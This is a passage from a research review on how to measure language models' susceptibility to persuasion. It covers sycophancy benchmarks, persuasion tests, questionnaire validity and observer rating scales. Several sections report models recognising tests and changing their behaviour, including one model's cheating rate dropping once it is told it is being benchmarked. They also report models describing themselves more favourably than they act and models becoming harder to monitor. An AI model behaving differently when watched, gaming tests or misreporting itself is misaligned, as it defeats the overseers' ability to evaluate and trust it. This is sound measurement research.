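Other tests of sycophancy also disagree. Syco-bench has four parts, which measure how far a model sides with the user against a friend, adjusts its position to the user's, prefers an idea because the user had it, and plays along with delusional statements. Models differed substantially on each part, but their scores on different parts were only weakly correlated, below .3 according to Celebi and colleagues. According to the benchmark's description, sycophancy may have several fairly independent aspects, or some of the parts may not measure it well.

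Unreliable scores could also explain low correlations, since noise in either test lowers the correlation between them. If two tests each had a reliability of .50, a true correlation of .60 would appear as .30. SycoLens is stronger evidence of a real difference because scores for its opinion lines agreed with one another, as did scores for its objections, so noise can't explain why the two sets of scores disagreed.

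Tests with the same name may also define sycophancy differently. *SycEval* counts answers that change after a rebuttal. A Gemini model had the highest rate of the three it tested, though all three were within six points of one another. *ELEPHANT* measures social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's self-image, for instance by telling both sides of the same moral conflict that they are right. A Gemini model was the least sycophantic on that test. Someone choosing a model to check medical facts would therefore need a different test from someone choosing one to give advice about a quarrel.

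The same problem affects safety tests more widely. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept that the developers set out to measure, such as bias or refusal. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks meant to measure different abilities often agreed as closely as those meant to measure the same one, so labels such as "reasoning" may not refer to separate abilities.

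Their method adapts a framework from psychology, in which researchers measure several characteristics, each with several methods. Two tests of the same characteristic ought to agree more than two tests of different characteristics that use the same method. Some AI benchmarks failed this check because they correlated more strongly with benchmarks of a similar design than with benchmarks of the same concept. A shared method can create agreement through features such as the lean towards "no" in SycoLens, or the social pressure common to both kinds of attack in SEA, the scam benchmark.

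Accuracy scores on BBQ, a widely used bias test, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore make a model seem less biased by improving its reasoning. But weak agreement between tests doesn't prove that any particular one is bad. Desai and colleagues point out that two benchmarks may define a broad concept in different but equally legitimate ways. They also had to assign many of the labels themselves.

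### A parallel from models as persuaders

Researchers have also compared tests in which the model does the persuading. These tests measure how well or how often a model persuades, not how easily others persuade it, so they are not direct evidence about susceptibility. But comparing them shows why tests with similar names can disagree.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published methods to a common set-up and ran them on the same fifteen models. In one method, the model tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. In another, it plays a con artist seeking donations, and in a third it has to get another model to say a secret word without noticing. GPT-4.1 mini played the target in every method that needed one.

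Seven models came first on at least one of the nine methods. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. One method had unreliable scores. The average rank correlation between the other eight was .25. These eight methods had reliabilities from .82 to .99, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation only to .29. Most of this agreement came from small models, which usually ranked near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was zero, although five models are very few for a correlation.

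Methods that called for honest argument agreed moderately with one another (.56), but methods that called for manipulation did not agree with these or with each other. This split is only suggestive, because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for having tried eighteen ways of grouping the methods.

Dementaviciute and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Zaman and colleagues (2026), who ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of six simulated environments. The rankings had an average correlation of .055 between environments, and Zaman and colleagues concluded that models have no stable propensity to manipulate. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate propensity, but the result doesn't support using one environment as a substitute for the others.

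### What else a score may track

General capability is the most obvious alternative explanation for a score. Dementaviciute and colleagues tested all fifteen models on knowledge and reasoning and on following instructions, and combined the results into a capability score. The method of persuading another model to adopt a contested opinion correlated with capability at .90, and the method about eating less meat at .63. If the two methods had nothing in common except capability, their expected correlation would be the product of those figures, .57. Their actual correlation was .56, and it fell to −.01 after controlling for capability, so their agreement probably reflected general capability rather than a shared ability to persuade.

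The same could easily happen with tests of susceptibility. Two tests of resistance that each correlated with capability at .8 would correlate with each other at .64, even if they shared nothing else. This is especially likely with tests that use false claims, because knowledge helps a model reject those claims. But capability doesn't fully explain why some models are more susceptible than others. In the experiment by Celebi and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B answered almost as many of the plain questions correctly as GPT-4 did, yet GPT-4 followed the false expert twice as often.

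Another problem is that scores depend partly on whether models are willing to do the task. One of the nine persuasion methods came from Ju and colleagues' experiment and had models write paragraphs supporting false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. If such corrections count as refusals, models declined between 12% and 84% of the time, and those that declined more often tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −.81). GPT-5.6 Sol's low score reflected reluctance more than a lack of skill. When the researchers scored only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

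A model that is generally reluctant to comply can also appear resistant to persuasion in a susceptibility test, as some agents did in SEA. Subtracting a matched control corrects for this reluctance only when the compliance rate can still rise or fall, so researchers also need to test requests that the model should grant.

*Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) argues that other biases may hide sycophancy, strengthen it or be mistaken for it. The paper therefore presents a factual question as a bet between two people, either the user and a friend or two of the user's friends. If a model favours the same position in both versions, the reason can't be that the user holds it.

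### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, and an influence cue can make a message look more artificial. For example, a stranger who mentions a famous scientist's endorsement and a one-minute deadline sounds more like an experimenter than one who simply asks a question. The lift then combines the cue's persuasive effect with the effect of recognising a test. If recognition changed the model's answers equally with and without the cue, it would not affect the lift.

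*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study that did not cover persuasion, compared how agents behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In each case, the agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for had a large effect, improving its performance when the stated purpose was correct and worsening it when the purpose was wrong. A model that mistakes a persuasion test for a test of helpfulness could likewise look more susceptible than it is.

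Newer models may behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If the findings hold up, comparing these two models on a test that is easy to recognise as a test would partly measure how each responds to being tested.

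Recognition also varies among models and over time. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, signals inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models. Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, and nobody can correct a score for the effect without that information.

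Researchers can read a model's reasoning to check whether it suspects a test, but this method may become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's tests of models before release, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Monitors usually rely on an agent's actions and its written reasoning. If the reasoning reveals less, it will be harder to tell a model that resisted a cue from one that recognised the experiment.

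### Prediction outside the test

The strongest evidence for a susceptibility score would be that it predicts how often people manage to manipulate the model in real use. SycoLens, Syco-bench and the nine-method comparison compare tests only with other tests. The study by Hsu and Arnesen compares tests with real use, but it examines how agents handle warnings and restrictions, not influence cues.

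Its results are still a reason for caution about rankings. Models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for those that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly, so a ranking from the tests could differ from a ranking in use. The direction of the gap was also unexpected, since people usually worry that models will behave better when they know someone is testing them. A developer who assumed that models always behave worse in real use would have corrected these six scores in the wrong direction.

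## Questionnaires and ratings compared with behaviour

Measuring a model's response to an influence cue takes thousands of messages, with and without the cue. Asking the model how it would respond would take far fewer. Questionnaires such as the StP-II have modest predictive value in people.

Two searches of the main preprint archive for machine learning found no study that gave models a human susceptibility-to-persuasion scale and compared their answers with their behaviour. One may exist elsewhere, such as in a psychology journal. The available evidence comes from questionnaires about personality, attitudes and intentions. Researchers have compared answers to a few of these with results from a test of sycophancy.

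### The early case for personality tests

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two standard questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions). To get a range of scores from each model, they combined 50 short biographies with different instructions and answer formats to simulate 1,250 respondents per model.

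Larger models trained to follow instructions did well by the usual standards for questionnaires. Google's Flan-PaLM 62B had reliabilities in the mid to high .90s. GPT-4o's scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at .90 on average, while the Llama 2 base models' scores were unrelated. Telling a model to adopt a trait also changed the social media posts it wrote.

However, these correlations compare simulated respondents within one model. They show that a model which plays a character as sociable on one questionnaire also does so on the other, but they don't tell us whether some models are more sociable than others without an assigned character.

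### Agreeing with opposite statements

Personality tests usually include reversed items, so that someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool". Some people tend to agree with both, which psychologists call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect in human surveys.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) measured the same tendency in models on a five-point scale. A respondent who strongly agreed with everything would have a bias of 4 points, and people average close to zero. The bias was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's bias was within the human range but higher than 89% of people's.

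Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated the trait from the bias in 56 models. They used two formulas, in which "ordinary" and "reversed" are the average raw answers to each kind of item:

trait = midpoint + (ordinary − reversed) / 2

bias = (ordinary + reversed) / 2 − midpoint

If a model answers 4 out of 5 to both "I usually follow expert advice" and "I usually ignore expert advice", its trait score is 3, the midpoint, and its bias is 1. The model would look deferential (4) on a test with only the ordinary item and independent (2) on a test with only the reversed item.

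Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models on the Big Five, compared with 9–16% between people. Some models favoured the high end of the scale and others the low end, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the bias. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The closed commercial models were less biased than the open ones, but still more biased than people overall.

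This bias can also make a test look reliable. Across 29 personality and risk-taking tests, the share of reversed items correlated at −.95 with how consistently the models answered. Tests with few or no reversed items had Cronbach's alphas of .85 to .96, but on balanced tests consistency fell to about zero. A persuasion scale could easily have this problem. Both STPS items described earlier, on listening to authority figures and on keeping promises, count agreement as susceptibility. A scale made entirely of such items could have a very high alpha even if the models differ only in how they use the numbers 1 to 7.

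Option labels can bias behavioural tests too, because a model may prefer option B whatever it offers. Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in choices between lotteries, so researchers need to balance the labels and positions of the options in behavioural tests as well.

### Desirable answers and unfamiliar factors

Reversed items do not detect a model that consistently describes itself in favourable terms. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic. Their behaviour may really have changed, but a respondent trying to make a good impression would give the same answers. The desirable answer to a question about giving in to flattery is equally obvious, so a model could deny giving in whatever it does in practice.

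Items that group together in people may also not do so in models. Factor analysis finds groups of items that respondents tend to answer alike. In people, the items of a Big Five test form roughly the five expected groups, but *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which models' answers formed arbitrary groups. If models don't answer a scale's authority items alike, the total score for those items has no clear meaning.

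There is no obvious way to fix this problem, because factor analysis needs a sample of individuals. Researchers can treat each model as one individual, which gives small samples. They can also create many individuals from one model by giving it invented biographies, but the result may then depend on the biographies.

### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

Jung and colleagues treated each of 17 models as an individual and gave it established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as people. Changing the punctuation before the answer usually left at least 75% of answers unchanged. Reversing the order of the answer options changed far more answers. Qwen2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism test.

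Scores on the questionnaires correlated much as theory predicts. Models that scored higher on sexism also scored higher on racism (a rank correlation of .47), and models that put more weight on fairness scored lower on hostile sexism (−.37). These correlations offer only limited support, because with 17 models the 95% interval around .47 runs from about zero to .78. Models that differed only in how strongly they favoured respectable answers would also produce both correlations.

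Jung and colleagues then gave the models ordinary tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advising people facing moral dilemmas. None of the questionnaires predicted behaviour well. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with better scores tended to behave worse. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but its letters for women were full of words about warmth and generosity.

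Safety training may explain this, since a blunt statement about women is easier to recognise as sensitive than a request for a reference letter. But each questionnaire had only one matching task, and stereotyped wording in a letter differs from hostile opinions. The results are good evidence that questionnaire scores can't replace a test of behaviour, but not that the questionnaires measure nothing.

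### A questionnaire written for models

Questionnaires written for humans might fail on language models simply because they ask about the wrong things. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about things models do, such as refusing too readily, adding disclaimers and agreeing sycophantically. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness, and verbosity. Each factor had an alpha of at least .93, and the same five appeared in both halves of the data.

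Contreras also collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five factors, and three LLM judges rated all 2,500. The table gives the correlations across models.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
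| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was .09 (95% interval −.07 to .18). The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78, so unreliability can't explain such a low figure. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness. People and LLM judges largely agreed on which models were guarded, but the models' self-reports were unrelated to either set of ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above average.

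Verbosity is a possible exception, but its interval includes zero, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (.12). Self-reports also didn't agree across formats. When Contreras replaced direct statements with short scenarios about the same tendencies, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the direct statements (−.07).

The responsiveness row illustrates the risk of checking questionnaires with LLM judges alone. Self-reports correlated fairly well with the judges' ratings (.53) but not with people's (.18), so a researcher without human raters would have thought the scale worked. The difference between the two correlations is only just significant (p = .04), and Contreras did not correct it for multiple tests.

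The study did not measure susceptibility directly. Some items covered sycophancy, but no separate sycophancy factor emerged, and the prompts did not test influence cues. Still, the study rules out the most obvious explanation for the failure of human questionnaires.

### Scenarios that work in people

In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) wrote short scenarios that ask for a number, such as how many points to give someone, and then a reason. They kept the 11 scenarios in which Chinese participants' responses correlated with their own Big Five questionnaire answers. An LLM judge scored the responses of 14 models, and the researchers adjusted these scores to match the human distribution.

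They measured the gap as the average squared difference between self-reported and behavioural scores on the five traits. It was 0.445 for people and ranged from 0.189 to 2.170 for the models, with 11 of the 14 above the human figure. Qwen3-1.7B had the smallest gap, but it mostly scored near the middle of the scale on both measures, so this isn't evidence of self-knowledge. Thirteen models reported less neuroticism than they showed. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, rated its neuroticism at 1.08 out of 5 but scored 3.39 on behaviour, which fits the concern that models give desirable answers.

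A questionnaire with a large gap between self-report and behaviour can still rank models correctly if all the models share the same error. Calculated from the published scores for the 14 models, the rank correlation between self-report and behaviour is about −.41 for neuroticism, −.23 for extraversion, −.18 for agreeableness, .26 for openness and .39 for conscientiousness. The average is close to zero, whereas the corresponding correlations in people were .38 to .56. Each model correlation is imprecise, and the way the researchers selected the scenarios raised the human ones. Even so, on two quite different instruments, models' self-descriptions are a poor guide to how they rank in behaviour.

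### Asking a model whether it will give way

Broad traits predict specific acts poorly even in people, so it might be better to ask a model whether it intends to do a particular thing. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with 11 models, using a questionnaire based on psychology's theory of planned behaviour, in which a stated intention is the closest predictor of an act. One of the four tasks was an Asch-style test of sycophancy, so this study is the closest thing to a susceptibility questionnaire checked against behaviour.

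They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and questionnaire version, and correlated intention with behaviour within each model. The average correlation was .47, the same as a standard estimate for people, when the questionnaire and the sycophancy test were in the same conversation, and −.07 when they were in separate conversations.

The questionnaire apparently changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Models' answers to it were correlated across the two arrangements (.59), but their sycophancy was not (−.02). Stating an intention seems to have influenced later behaviour, much as the earlier exchange does in a commitment experiment. A practical test should therefore measure behaviour in a separate conversation from the questionnaire.

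The result for sycophancy doesn't extend to every test. On a test of whether models' confidence matched their accuracy, the correlation only fell from .67 to .53. Kocielnik and colleagues also compare one model under different settings, and changing the temperature or random seed may not create a lasting difference for a questionnaire to detect. They show that a stated intention is a poor guide to sycophancy in the next conversation, but they don't test whether such questions could rank different models.

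Assigning a model a personality gives mixed results. Han and colleagues told 12 models to be agreeable. This greatly raised the models' self-reported agreeableness but had little or no effect on whether they adopted a user's opinion about a moral dilemma. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models, though the relationship was reversed in GPT-OSS 20B. The two findings are compatible because Han and colleagues compared an agreeable character with the model's default, and most models in the later study were less sycophantic when playing a character than by default. An agreeable character can therefore be more sycophantic than a disagreeable one but no more sycophantic than the default model.

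### Ratings by observers

If a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, people can instead read its conversations and rate what it did. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a short scale for this. It suits conversations about personal problems, where there is no correct answer for the model to abandon.

They began with dictionary definitions and earlier research, from which they wrote 30 items covering nine possible aspects of sycophancy. In three studies with 877 participants in total, each person read one conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The researchers dropped items that performed badly, including those on sincerity, and ended with eight items in three facets:

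| Facet | Items | Example of what observers rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 3 | Whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint |
| Obsequiousness | 3 | Whether it flattered the user excessively |
| Excitement | 2 | Whether it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation |

To validate the scale, Rehani and colleagues instructed chatbots either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. In the second study, the sycophantic version scored 4.09 out of 5 and the challenging version 2.70. A third study with new participants and conversations found a smaller but still large difference (3.94 against 2.92). The three-facet structure also fitted the new data acceptably on most measures, and much better than a single factor. Alphas for the whole scale were .86 and .83.

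People trusted obsequious chatbots less (correlations of −.26 and −.34 in the two studies) and excited ones more (.24 and .25), while uncritical agreement made no difference. Two chatbots with the same total score could therefore make quite different impressions, so the facet scores are more informative than the total. It is also debatable whether excitement is sycophantic at all, and Rehani and colleagues suggest that it may be the least necessary of the three facets.

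Three language models then rated all 838 conversations and separated the two versions even more sharply, by 2.0 to 2.4 points. Using models as raters makes the scale easy to apply, but each model rated each conversation only once, so it isn't known how stable the ratings are. It is also unclear which model versions did the rating, because the methods and discussion sections list different ones.

The scale clearly distinguishes a chatbot instructed to flatter from one instructed to disagree. Nobody has yet shown that it can rank ordinary models, whose differences are probably much smaller. The alphas measure how well the items agree with each other when one reader rates a chatbot, so a reader's general dislike of the chatbot could raise them. They don't show that two readers would agree about the same conversation, or that a model would score the same in other conversations. Scores also varied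 somewhat by topic, so comparing models would require using the same user messages for each.

Contreras's data suggest that observers can rank models, but that reliable rankings need many ratings. With a median of 37 human ratings per model, the reliability of the averages was .62 for guardedness and .31 for both deference and verbosity. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, a reliability of .80 would take about 90 ratings per model for guardedness and about 330 for the other two.

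To measure susceptibility with a sycophancy scale, a researcher would have observers rate matched conversations with and without a cue. Without this comparison, even reliable ratings would not measure susceptibility. A model that is enthusiastic with everybody would score highly on excitement without responding to any cue, and a model could score highly on uncritical agreement because the user happened to be right.
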